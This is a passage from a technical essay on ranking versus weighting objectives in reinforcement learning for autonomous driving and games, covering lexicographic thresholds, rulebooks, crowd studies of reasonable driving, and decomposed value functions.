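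The losses can build up because the filter compares each action with the best one available now rather than the best one at the start. When a car edges into a busy junction, each move forward may be only slightly riskier than stopping. But after each move, the car's safest remaining option is worse than before, so the cutoff falls too. The bound is a worst case that a car may never come near, but the guarantee gives no reason to expect the losses to stay well below it.

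Tercan and Prabhu describe the same difficulty in earlier methods with relative thresholds. Researchers have proved that one of these methods reaches the desired policy if its thresholds are small enough, but thresholds that small are usually too tight to allow for the designer's other preferences. Ordinary Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. With thresholds, the best next action can depend on what the agent has already gained or lost, which the current state doesn't record, so the equation no longer holds.

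One example is a maze in which the first objective is to reach the exit and the second is to avoid penalty squares. Only the exit gives reward for the first objective. With a fixed threshold and discounting, only the final move can reach the threshold, so until then the agent optimizes only for reaching the exit and walks over penalty squares. Without discounting, every move ties on the first objective because the agent could always reach the exit later, so it may never go there.

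A relative threshold can also let an agent put off acting forever. If the exit is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, waiting one more step lowers the value by at most 0.05. This is well within a threshold of 0.2, and the same is true at the next step. Li and Czarnecki's car could have had this problem with its traffic rules. The penalty for failing to proceed is only 0.02 a step, so the law filter alone would let the car wait at the junction indefinitely. The hand-written rule at the bottom of the ranking counters this by favoring acceleration.

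### Are thresholds weights under another name?

No single reward is equivalent to a strict ranking, but a ranking with a threshold above zero is no longer strict. The threshold determines how much safety the car may give up for a less important goal, as a weight does. Both methods also require the same number of choices, since four components have three thresholds when ranked and three independent weight ratios when combined into one reward.

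Thresholds depend on units in the same way. If the designer doubles the penalty for a collision, a safety threshold of 0.2 allows half as much extra risk.

With a weighted sum, however, the car takes a larger risk only for a larger gain, whereas with a threshold it takes any risk up to the limit for even a small gain and never goes beyond it. Suppose that only collisions are penalised, and that one action has a 2% chance of leading to a collision and another has a 21% chance. Leaving discounting aside, a threshold of 0.2 treats them as equally safe, so the car will take the second if it is slightly more comfortable. With a weighted sum, the car would make that mistake only if comfort had an enormous weight.

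A relative threshold can also make the choice depend on an action that the car doesn't take. In the lane-change example, suppose accelerating scored −0.28 on safety instead of −0.50. It would still fail the filter, because braking, which the car doesn't choose, scores −0.02 and sets the cutoff at −0.22. If braking were impossible, holding speed would be the safest action at −0.10, the cutoff would fall to −0.30, and accelerating would pass. Accelerating would also pass the law filter, so the rule that prefers acceleration could then select it. With a fixed weighted sum, removing one action never changes which of two others scores higher.

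Thresholds have the practical advantage that each one concerns a single component. A designer may find it easier to say how much extra collision risk is negligible than how many traffic offences a collision is worth. But 0.2 was clearly not a negligible risk, and Li and Czarnecki chose the final value by watching how the car performed, much as other designers choose weights. The filter may also keep or reject actions because of noise if the networks' errors are larger than the threshold.

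### Ranking safety above speed among pedestrians

Deshpande, Vaufreydaz and Spalanzani (2021), in *Navigation in Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied Li and Czarnecki's method to streets in the CARLA simulator with up to 30 pedestrians near the car. They ranked only two objectives, safety and speed, and trained two versions of the agent, one of which could remember recent scenes. Both versions finished every test trip without a collision, on the training streets and in two unfamiliar towns. Equivalent agents trained with a single reward avoided collisions on 96% to 98% of trips.

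The ranked agents were also faster, so their safety did not come from timid driving. Without memory, the average speed on the training streets rose from 3.5 to 5.6 metres per second, and the number of stops per trip fell from 11.5 to 6.1. With memory, the gains were smaller, from 5.1 to 6.0 metres per second and from 7.0 stops to 6.1.

Each figure comes from only 100 trips, and an agent that crashes on 2% of its trips has a 13% chance of completing 100 without a crash. But all four comparisons went the same way, so luck in the test trips is unlikely to explain the results. A more likely explanation is the reward that Deshpande and colleagues gave the single-reward agents, which added the safety and speed terms without weights. The penalty was 4 points for a collision and 1 point for each 0.1-second time step spent standing still, so waiting 0.4 seconds for a pedestrian was penalized as much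 as hitting one. Ranking worked better than this sum, but a larger collision penalty might have done so too.

Deshpande and colleagues also defined the threshold as a percentage of the best value instead of a fixed amount. When safety consists only of penalties, its values are negative, and this kind of threshold can become more permissive as the situation becomes more dangerous. With a hypothetical threshold of 120%, the car would accept an action that scored −0.12 when its best action scored −0.10, but would accept one that scored −2.4 when its best action scored −2.

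Researchers have since added more levels. For junctions without traffic lights, Abouelazm and colleagues rank safety first, then collision risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort.

### Ranking changes to the policy

All these cars choose from a short list of actions. A real steering wheel can be at any angle, so there is no list to filter. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, rank changes to the policy instead of actions. For each objective $i$, their method calculates a gradient $g_i$, the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters to improve that objective fastest. It then looks for the adjustment $d$ closest to what the lowest of the $M$ objectives wants, among those that make no objective worse:

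$$\min_d\ \lVert d - g_M \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i^{\top} d \ge 0 \ \text{ for } i = 1, \ldots, M$$

Suppose a network has two parameters. Safety improves in the direction $(1, 0)$, and speed improves in the direction $(-1, 1)$. Following speed alone would make the car less safe by reducing the first parameter. The closest adjustment that does not reduce safety is $(0, 1)$, which leaves safety unchanged and still improves speed.

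If the method always did this, safety might never improve beyond its current level. So at each update it picks a random position in the ranking, improves the objective there and protects the ones above it. Tercan and Prabhu had proposed a related method, which raises each objective to a threshold before turning to the next. In their maze with the exit as the top priority, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. Qiu and colleagues wanted to avoid thresholds because setting them requires designers to know the scale of the rewards.

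They tested their method on a point that moved across a map and had to stay inside the boundary, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. Averaged over ten training runs, the method met all three objectives. Tercan and Prabhu's method and another ranked method did not avoid the obstacle, although both earned more reward for reaching the goal. The new method also failed to avoid the obstacle when it always worked on the lowest-priority objective instead of picking one at random. With two goals, the new method reached both, whichever was ranked higher, while each of the alternatives missed at least one objective.

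The result was less clear in a harder test, where a simulated humanoid had to stay upright, move forward and save energy, in that order of priority. Qiu and colleagues compared their method with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the usual weighted sum of the three objectives.

| Objective, in order of priority | Weighted sum | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Staying upright (higher is better) | 571 | 543 |
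| Moving forward (higher is better) | 62 | 108 |
| Energy cost (lower is better) | 27 | 16 |

The ranked agent did much better on the two lower priorities but slightly worse on the top one, staying upright, which is the opposite of what a ranking is supposed to achieve. The drop is smaller than the variation between runs, so it may be chance. Qiu and colleagues attribute it to the random choice of objective, which left only part of the training for staying upright. If they are right, setting the thresholds to zero did not remove the tradeoff. The balance between objectives would still depend partly on how much training each one gets, and giving them equal shares is also a choice about that balance.

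The constraint on each update also protects only what the agent has already learned, as estimated from a limited number of trials. It doesn't ensure that the final policy is the best for the top objective.

### Learning from recorded data

An agent that learns by trial and error has to crash to learn how to avoid crashing. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training only on recorded behaviour. It first trains a network to reduce safety costs, then trains the same network to earn more reward while keeping it close to the recorded behaviour. If there are several safety costs, it trains the network to reduce them in order of priority.

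The second stage could make the network forget what it learned in the first. To prevent this, the method scores each recorded action with a weighted sum, its benefit for reward minus $\lambda$ times its effect on cost. The designer sets a budget for the cost instead of choosing $\lambda$ directly. The algorithm then raises $\lambda$ when the estimated cost is over budget and lowers it, to zero if necessary, when the estimated cost is under budget.

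Yang and colleagues tested the version of LexiSafe with one safety cost on 12 simulated robot tasks. It stayed within its safety budget on all of them, as did two of the five methods they compared it with. LexiSafe earned slightly more reward on average than the better of these two, 0.79 against 0.77 on one set of tasks and 0.61 against 0.54 on the other, but it also had higher safety costs. On the first set, it used 65% of its safety budget on average, while the other method used 15%. LexiSafe did better if any cost within the budget is acceptable, but the other method did better if safety comes first and less harm is always preferable.

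They also tried the version with several costs on recorded driving from MetaDrive, another simulator, with separate costs for crashes and speeding. Whichever cost they ranked first came under control first, then the other did, and then the reward rose. For comparison, they trained agents on weighted sums, with a weight of 1 on speeding and between 10 and 5,000 on crashes. None of these agents reliably met the safety limits.

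LexiSafe adjusted its weights during training, though, and the agents with weighted sums could not, so the experiment may show the benefit of automatic adjustment more than that of ranking. With either order, the agent also ended up within both limits. As Tercan and Prabhu point out, when an agent can meet every limit, their order does not affect which policy is best. A ranking matters when the car has to break one limit to keep another, such as braking late to avoid a crash or speeding up to get out of the way, and this experiment did not isolate such cases.

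## Is it the splitting or the ranking that helps?

Unlike the scalar cars, the ranked cars in the experiments by Li and Czarnecki and by Deshpande and colleagues learned a separate value for each objective and chose actions by a ranking instead of a sum. Either change is possible without the other. A planner can rank whole trajectories without learning any values, and an agent can learn separate values and then add them up.

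### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy specified what its cars should do. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero meaning full compliance. If a speed-limit rule gave any speeding a score of 1, a car that had to speed for a moment would have no reason to slow down again. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time the car spends above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess.

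A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority that may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some higher-ranked rule } r' \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

In other words, wherever $x$ breaks a rule more badly than $y$, it must do better on a more important rule.

Suppose a vehicle has stopped in the car's lane and the car has four options. A score of 1 means the option breaks the rule.

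| Option | Gets stuck | Crosses the line | Passes or stops too close | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the vehicle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Short |
| Cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | Long |
| Cross the line and swing wide | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The rule against getting stuck ranks highest and path length ranks lowest. The line and clearance rules lie between them, neither ranked above the other. Stopping is therefore the worst option, and crossing the line beats swinging wide because it is shorter. But the rulebook doesn't rank squeezing past against crossing the line, since each option breaks one of the two unranked rules. Crossing is best if the developer ranks clearance above the line, and squeezing past is best if the line ranks above clearance. The planner for nuTonomy's test car produced these two paths when Censi and colleagues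 gave it the two orders.

Adding a priority between unranked rules never reverses a preference already in the rulebook. A regulator could therefore set a few priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. Censi and colleagues think that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities concerning safety and liability, after public debate.

Another of their experiments shows how much such a choice can matter. A car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles suddenly appear 12 metres ahead, one in the opposite lane and one coming the wrong way in the car's own lane. They are too close for the car to avoid a collision. If all collisions count the same, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to brake. If avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault ranks higher, it stays in its lane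 and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

In 2019, nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200.

### Orders that change with the situation

With many rules, ranking every pair becomes impractical. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for driving systems, formalises 19 rules, which could be ordered in more than $10^{35}$ ways. It sorts the rules into seven groups, such as safety-critical rules, road compliance and passenger comfort, and ranks the groups.

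The order of priorities can also depend on the situation. An ambulance on duty can put progress above road compliance and drive against the flow of traffic. At a busy junction, a car should give more priority to being predictable, because hesitation confuses other drivers. A car with weak brakes should give more priority to keeping its distance.

This flexibility brings back a difficulty with weights, which may also need to change from place to place. The designer has to choose an order for each kind of situation, and the car has to identify which situation it is in.

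### Do people agree with a ranking?

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, tested whether a ranking matches what people consider reasonable driving. They simulated several ways for a car to drive through each of 92 traffic scenes. Sixty-five annotators, all with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, watched pairs of videos of the same scene and chose the more reasonable driving in each pair. They made 40,560 choices on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

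On 45% of the pairs, more than nine in ten annotators agreed. On 11%, they split 60 to 40 or closer.

Experts had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing any of these choices. Helou and colleagues compared it with models trained on the choices, using the same 14 violation scores. They tested the models on scenes left out of training.

| Model | How it decides | Agreement with the crowd's preference |
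|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Vote of many decision trees | 82.3% |
| Logistic regression | Weighted sum of violation scores | 79.1% |
| Rulebook | Experts' ranking | 78.4% |
| Decision tree | Series of yes-or-no splits | 76.4% |

The rulebook could not rank 118 of the pairs, so a small decision tree handled those. The median annotator agreed with the crowd 84.1% of the time, so no model could be expected to do much better. The results for the ranking and the weighted sum are too close to separate, since each figure has a margin of two to three points. They don't favour ranking over weights as a description of what people want. However, on the pairs it could rank by itself, the rulebook matched the crowd's choice 78.9% of the time without any training data.

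The rulebook made different mistakes from the weighted sum and the random forest. In one scene, the car hit either a pedestrian or a vehicle, and 29 of 34 annotators preferred the collision with the vehicle. The weighted sum and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. The rulebook could not make this mistake because avoiding pedestrians was its top rule. In another scene, the car could either go slightly onto the wrong side of the road or pass far too close to a vehicle on its right. The rulebook ranked staying on the correct side of the road above keeping clear of the vehicle, so it chose the close pass, which all 14 annotators rejected. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring small violations of a higher rule, with the cutoff learned from data.

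The videos covered only sunny weather and two simple maps, with no traffic lights or bicycles, and did not always show clearly whether a collision had happened. Speed and comfort are also hard to judge from a simulation.

Chang and colleagues' own ranking matched the crowd's choice on 80.9% of the same pairs. When they chose a separate order for each scene, always keeping safety-critical rules first, agreement rose to between 85% and 86%. They appear to have chosen and scored these orders on the same data, so some of the gain was guaranteed. But one change makes sense. Where pedestrians walked up close to the car, the standard order made it swerve to keep its distance, while most people wanted it to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

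The wording of a rule can matter as much as its rank. Chang and colleagues tried counting a car as on the wrong side of the road only when its centre was there, rather than when any part of it was. This changed the ranking's choice in 69 pairs and lowered its agreement with the crowd by two points.

### Ranking with a single number

A planner can follow a ranking without keeping the components separate. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022) give each rule a reward larger than the rewards for all lower rules combined. With three rules, the rewards are about 8.1, 4.0 and 2.0 points, so a trajectory that satisfies only the top rule scores about 8.1, while one that satisfies only the other two scores about 6. A smaller term decides between trajectories that satisfy the same rules, based on how comfortably they satisfy each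 rule or how badly they break it.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, also consider how badly a trajectory breaks each rule. They point out that a strict ranking of exact scores is too sensitive. If one trajectory scores 3.005 on the top rule and 100 on the next, and another scores 3.006 and 2, the ranking picks the first because of a difference of 0.001. Their planner therefore rounds each violation into a band before comparing trajectories.

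In their example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding collisions ranks first, then making progress, then staying in the lane. The bands run from 0 to 1 for collisions, 0 to 6 for lack of progress and 0 to 3 for leaving the lane. The planner packs them into one number by giving each rule its own binary digits, which in this case amounts to

$$\text{cost} = 32 \times \text{collision} + 4 \times \text{lack of progress} + \text{leaving the lane}$$

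Passing the vehicle and returning to the lane falls into bands 0, 1 and 1, for a cost of 5. Staying in the lane with little progress falls into bands 0, 5 and 0, for a cost of 20. A trajectory with a collision costs at least 32, more than the worst trajectory without one, which costs 27.

This works because the planner scores one predicted trajectory at a time. A learning agent minimises the average cost over all possible outcomes, and averaging does not preserve the ranking. A one-in-eight chance of a collision would add 4 to the expected cost, the same as losing one band of progress, so the agent would accept a collision risk of almost one in eight to gain a band.

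Researchers have still tried to build rankings into scalar rewards for learning. In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained agents in the CARLA simulator to pass an object blocking their lane. German law generally forbids crossing a solid line but allows it when the lane is blocked. The reward penalizes colliding, leaving the lane and leaving the road. As the car approaches an obstacle, the penalties for leaving the lane and the road fall to a tenth of their usual size, while the collision penalty stays the same.

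This change in the reward had no clear effect on agents that controlled acceleration and steering directly. Agents did much better when they chose a short trajectory for a separate controller to follow, and adding the changing reward then improved the results further. How the agent controlled the car therefore seems to have mattered more than the ranking. The simulator also signalled to the agent when an obstacle was near, whereas a real car would have to detect the obstacle itself. When the best agent failed, it had usually returned to its own lane too early.

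*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) converts a ranking into fixed weights. Each level's weight is a fixed fraction of the weight above it. If the fraction were one half, for example, the weights would be 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Collision rates were 21% lower on average than with other rewards. But the new reward also included a detailed measure of the risk from nearby vehicles, so the improvement may not have come from the weights.

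### Separate values with and without a ranking

Abouelazm and colleagues (2026) compared agents in a way that begins to separate the effect of splitting from the effect of ranking. The agents had to cross junctions without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator, in light, medium and dense traffic. They were tested at junctions they had not seen in training.

The ranked agent passes camera images and laser scans through a shared encoder, a network that turns them into a compact description of the scene. Five smaller networks, or heads, use this description to estimate the returns for safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Li and Czarnecki had used a separate network, with its own selected inputs, for each learned objective. With a shared encoder, the designer doesn't have to select inputs by hand, and adding an objective takes only another head.

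Each head predicts a range of possible returns for every action, from the worst outcomes to the best. It does this by estimating quantiles, such as the return that the car will fall short of one time in ten. To compare actions on component $i$, the agent finds the best value that any action achieves at each of $K$ quantiles and measures how far each action falls short on average:

$$\text{score}_i(a) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big|\,Z_{i,k}(a) - \max_{a'} Z_{i,k}(a')\,\Big|$$

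Here $Z_{i,k}(a)$ is the estimate for action $a$ at quantile $k$, rescaled so that components measured in different units become comparable.

Abouelazm and colleagues designed this score to use the whole distribution instead of a single statistic, but two actions' scores differ only by the difference in their average returns. No action can exceed the best value at any quantile, so an action's average shortfall is the average of the best values minus the action's own average, and the best values are the same for every action. Suppose one action's bad, middling and good outcomes are worth −6, −1 and 1, and another's are worth −3, −2 and −1. The best values are −3, −1 and 1, and both actions fall short by 1 on average, so they tie even though the first has a much worse bad outcome.

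As in Li and Czarnecki's method, the agent then filters the actions by each component in order of priority. Two actions are tied on a component if their scores differ by no more than a tolerance, and the agent compares only tied actions on the next component. Finally, it picks at random from the remaining actions.

Three other agents serve as controls. One has a single head trained on a weighted sum, with weights that shrink at each level as in the 2025 reward. An ensemble has as many heads as the ranked agent, but all of them learn that same weighted sum, so it shows how much a larger network helps. The third has a separate head for each component but chooses the action with the highest average value across them. These are the results in the densest traffic:

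| Agent | Trips completed | Trips with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| One scalar reward | 43% | 54% |
| Ensemble, scalar reward | 50% | 49% |
| Separate heads, averaged | 39% | 60% |
| Separate heads, ranked | 64% | 35% |

Learning the components separately did not help by itself, since the agent that averaged its heads did worse than both scalar agents. The order was the same in medium traffic. In light traffic, the ranked agent still did best, completing 82% of trips, and the averaging agent did worst, completing 59%.

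The comparison still leaves out an agent that combines separate heads using the scalar agents' weights, which might have done better than the averaged one. The averaged agent may have done badly because it gave comfort as much weight as safety, while the scalar agents' weights favoured the higher levels. Averaging can also mislead if each head predicts value as if the car will later optimise only that head's component. The results show that the ranking beat a plain average by 25 points, but not that it would beat a good weighted sum of the same heads.

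The scalar agents may also have had poor weights. Nearly all their failed trips ended in collisions, so a larger safety weight might have helped, but Abouelazm and colleagues report only one weighting. They trained each agent three times from different random starting points, and the results had a standard deviation of 18 points for the single scalar reward and 4 points for the ranked agent. The same group designed both the ranking and the weights it was tested against, and nobody has yet repeated the comparison on other kinds of road or in another simulator.

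Even the best agent crashed on more than a third of its trips in dense traffic. Ranking safety first does not make a car safe if its estimates of safety are poor.

### Comparing risks by a different statistic

Abouelazm and colleagues also tried ranking actions by other summaries of the predicted returns. In dense traffic, the agent completed only 22% of trips when it used the average of the worst outcomes, a common measure of risk, and 37% when it used a measure that combines the average and the variance. Both tests used a tolerance of 0.4. At that tolerance the agent completed 46% of trips with their own score, so the fair comparison is with 46% rather than 64%.

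They blame the failures on reducing a distribution to one statistic, but that can't be the whole explanation, because their own score also depends only on the average. A more likely cause is that the worst outcomes are rare in training, so the agent's estimates of them are the least reliable. That would make the measure that looks best suited to safety the hardest to learn.

### Why a strict ranking can leave a car standing still

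Suppose a car is waiting at a junction with a wide gap in the traffic. Its network estimates the safety value of waiting at −0.010 and of pulling out at −0.012, but either estimate could be wrong by 0.01. Under a strict ranking, the car waits, however much progress it would make by going.

One needless wait would do little harm, but the network is likely to repeat the error at the next step because the scene hardly changes while the car stands still. The tolerance prevents this by comparing actions on progress when their difference in safety is too small to trust. In 2025, Abouelazm and colleagues had warned that weighted sums could lead to the same outcome, since an agent may learn never to move if progress has the lowest weight.

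A larger tolerance lets the car take more risk to make progress. In dense traffic, raising the tolerance from 0.2 to 0.4 cut the best agent's completed trips from 64% to 46%, fewer than the ensemble with a scalar reward completed. That drop is almost as large as the ranked agent's advantage over the single scalar reward. Abouelazm and colleagues tried only these two values, so it is unclear how small the tolerance could be before the car stopped moving.

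### Using the ranking during training

Using the ranking during training also helped, raising the share of completed trips in dense traffic from 61% to 64%. When the agent updates its estimate for one component, it can consider all later actions or, as Li and Czarnecki's agent did, only those that the higher-ranked components allow. The increase came from considering only the allowed actions.

It also raised the share with collisions from 34% to 35%, and collisions rose by about 4 points in both medium and light traffic. These increases are small compared with the variation between runs, but collisions rose in every case, even though the method is meant to put safety first. Without the ranking in training, about 4% of trips in dense traffic ended without the car arriving, colliding or leaving the road, presumably because time ran out. Almost no trips ended this way when the ranking was used.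 The agent may have learned to move in situations where it had previously waited too long, and may sometimes have crashed as a result.

Using the ranking in training mattered more when the order was incomplete. Abouelazm and colleagues tested an order like those in rulebooks, which didn't rank risk and lane keeping against each other. In dense traffic, the agent completed 50% of trips when it used this order only for driving, and 64% when it also used it in training. The 64% result was as good as the result with the full ranking, so the designer did not need to decide whether risk or lane keeping came first.

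## What happens when separately learned values are added up?

Adding separately learned values is simpler than ranking them and needs no thresholds, but it brings back the weighted sum and the limits on what it can express. If the designer adds the values correctly, the agent has the same objective as it would under one scalar reward. However, the designer can see more of what the agent expects, and the agent may learn faster or slower.

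### Why the values add up

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of components, $R = \sum_i w_i R_i$, and the agent follows a fixed policy $\pi$. Let $Q_i^\pi$ be the value of an action when only component $i$ counts. Then

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^\pi(s,a)$$

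Adding the weighted values relies only on the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so it works even when the components depend on each other. If braking has a value of −1 for safety and −3 for progress, and the weights are 10 for safety and 1 for progress, the total is −13. An agent that learned a single value for the same policy would also get −13.

The proof works only if all the components share a discount factor and every $Q_i^\pi$ refers to the same policy. Designers can easily break the second condition without noticing.

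### When each component plans for itself

Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the agent's next action will be the best one. If each component has its own Q-learner, that means the best one for that component alone:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$$

Each learner's estimate then assumes that it will choose every later action. The agent can take only one action at a time, and with positive weights

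$$\sum_i w_i \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a') \ \ge\ \max_{a'} \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s',a')$$

so the sum is too high whenever the components favour different next actions.

Suppose a car is waiting at a junction, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. Crossing earns 1 point for progress and carries an expected collision penalty of 0.2, so crossing now is worth 0.8. Waiting one step and then crossing is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the car should cross now. But the safety learner values waiting at 0, because its own policy is to keep waiting forever, and the progress learner values waiting at 0.9, because its own policy is to cross at the next step. Adding these values gives waiting 0.9, which is more than the 0.8 for crossing, so the car waits. The values are the same at every later step, so it never crosses.

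Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, identified both the problem and a remedy. In their design, each subagent has its own reward and reports a value for every action to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest total. They showed that the overall policy is suboptimal when the subagents use Q-learning but optimal when they use a rule called Sarsa. Sarsa replaces Q-learning's maximum over next actions with the value of the action actually taken next, which here is the arbitrator's choice. If the arbitrator would cross at the next step, the safety learner's value for waiting becomes −0.18, and the total is the correct 0.72.

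Separate planning can also make a car reckless. If a safety learner's value estimates assume the car will brake hard at the next step, they will underestimate the danger of accelerating now. This might partly explain why the driving agent with averaged heads crashed so often.

### An agent that waits for ever

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when an agent of this kind gets stuck. In one example, the agent stands on a grid with a fruit one step away in each of three directions and a wall in the fourth. Each fruit is worth 1 point and has its own learner, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent eats one fruit, the other two are two steps away, but if it walks into the wall, it stays where it is and all three are still one step away.

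| Option | Sum of the separate values | What the agent could really earn |
|---|---|---|
| Eat one fruit now | 1 + 2 × 0.81 = 2.62 | 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 = 2.47 |
| Wait one step | 3 × 0.9 = 2.70 | 0.9 × 2.47 = 2.22 |

The separate values are too high for both options because the agent can't eat several fruits at once. They exaggerate waiting more, because each of the three learners' values is calculated as if the agent will take that learner's preferred action at the next step. The agent therefore walks into the wall indefinitely and earns nothing. Laroche and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it can't decide between food and water. A coin toss would solve the donkey's problem, but it wouldn't help the agent because waiting scores strictly higher.

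In this example, the agent gets stuck at any discount factor between 0.5 and 1. Laroche and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the agent can undo every move, no reward is negative, and the discount factor is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four actions, the limit is one third, and a reward five steps away then counts for about 0.4% of its full value. A car that made ten decisions a second with that factor would ignore almost everything more than half a second ahead.

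The researchers tested the theory on Pac-Boy, a maze game in which the player earns 1 point per fruit and loses 10 for touching a ghost. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a separate planner for each fruit, the player went to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. With a factor of 0.4, it played almost perfectly when the rewards were exact, but it could no longer detect distant fruit when the researchers added random noise to the rewards.

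When each learner evaluated the agent's shared policy, as Russell and Zimdars had proposed, the agent played almost perfectly at a factor of 0.9 and handled noise much better. Laroche and colleagues prove that this method finds the best overall policy if every learner sees the full state. If each learner sees only its own part, it can't predict what the others will make the agent do, so the guarantee no longer holds. This is a drawback because small inputs are one of the main reasons to split the values. The method still worked in Pac-Boy, where each learner saw only the player's position and whether its own fruit was there.

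### Ms. Pac-Man and the benefit of small problems

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) showed that separately learned values can work better when each one depends on fewer inputs. In a simple game, an agent collects five fruits from ten possible places. With the same network, an agent that learned a separate value for each place did clearly better than one that learned a single value. When each part of the network received only the agent's position and one fruit, the agent with separate values improved further, while the agent with a single value got worse.

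Van Seijen and colleagues then turned to Ms. Pac-Man, one of the harder Atari games for learning agents at the time. The player eats pellets and fruit while avoiding four ghosts. They gave every object its own reward and had the agent learn close to 1,800 value functions, each for reaching one location in a maze. The full game has about $10^{77}$ states, but each of these functions had to cover only about a thousand.

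| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier program | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |

The agent avoided the standstill by having every function predict what would happen if the player moved at random. The functions then all evaluate the same policy, so their values add up correctly, but the total is the value of random play. Choosing the best action by that measure worked well, although van Seijen and colleagues say the result is generally not optimal. Laroche and colleagues point out that the method is weak near danger, since an agent whose values assume random moves will refuse to cross a bridge because random steps would take it over the edge.

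Much of the success also came from knowledge that the designers put in by hand. They extracted each object's position from the screen, added a 1,000-point penalty for touching a ghost, set each object's value from the points it earned, and added two components that encouraged exploration. When they gave the extracted positions to A3C, a standard algorithm with a single value, its score rose from 2,168 to 2,423 points, so the better input explains little of the gap. They did not run a similar test for the rest of the hand-made knowledge.

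The designers still had to set weights after splitting the reward. An early version's score rose to about 10,000 points and then fell. When only a few pellets remained, the ghost penalties outweighed them, and the agent became too cautious to finish the level. The designers fixed this by rescaling the total value of everything edible to between 0 and 1 and reducing the ghost penalty to 10. The weight of points relative to danger then depended on what was left in the maze, so the agent was no longer maximising a fixed weighted sum.

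### Finding faults in a reward

Separate values can also help a designer who does not want to change how the agent behaves. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) adapts soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for tasks with continuous actions such as steering. The network predicts a separate value for each reward component under the agent's shared policy, and the agent maximises the sum of these values.

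Although the sum is mathematically the same as before, MacGlashan and colleagues' simplest version performed worse than the original algorithm on eight simulated tasks. Part of the problem was the original algorithm's safeguard against overestimates, which trains two value networks and uses the lower prediction. Taking the lower prediction for each component separately mixes the lowest values from both networks, so the total is too low. The researchers instead took every component from whichever network had the lower total. They also used a training method that stops the components from pulling the shared network in conflicting directions. With both changes, the split version slightly outperformed the original on average.

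A component's influence is how much the agent's chosen action would shift if that component were removed. It shows which components matter, and it can differ greatly from the component's value. For example, a large reward that the agent will receive whatever it does has almost no influence.

One of three examples of finding and repairing a fault comes from Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The predicted landing reward stayed flat after touchdown when it should have been rising. The simulator gives this reward many steps after touchdown, and nothing in the agent's observations changed during that time. The researchers added an observation that recorded how long the craft had been still, and the prediction improved.

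The predicted crash penalty in the same game sometimes rose above zero, which is impossible for a penalty. Forcing it to stay negative made the predictions easier to interpret but did not improve the landings.

MacGlashan and colleagues' last example was a two-legged robot that learned to stand still on an obstacle course. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, because a robot that moves at random falls often and rarely walks. They started the weight on falling at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training, and the robot made significantly more early progress. Knox and colleagues had proposed a similar remedy for cars that learn to stay parked, but had not tested it.

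The agent eventually learned good policies on these well-known benchmarks without any repairs, so the examples show how to diagnose a fault more than how much time the method would save on a new task. Six of the seven researchers had also worked on Sony's racing agent, which beat champion players of the driving game Gran Turismo, but the team didn't test the method on racing. The researchers also warn that the component values describe only the current policy. A designer can change the weights and immediately recompute the total, but can't use it to predict how the agent would behave after retraining.

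### Explaining a single action

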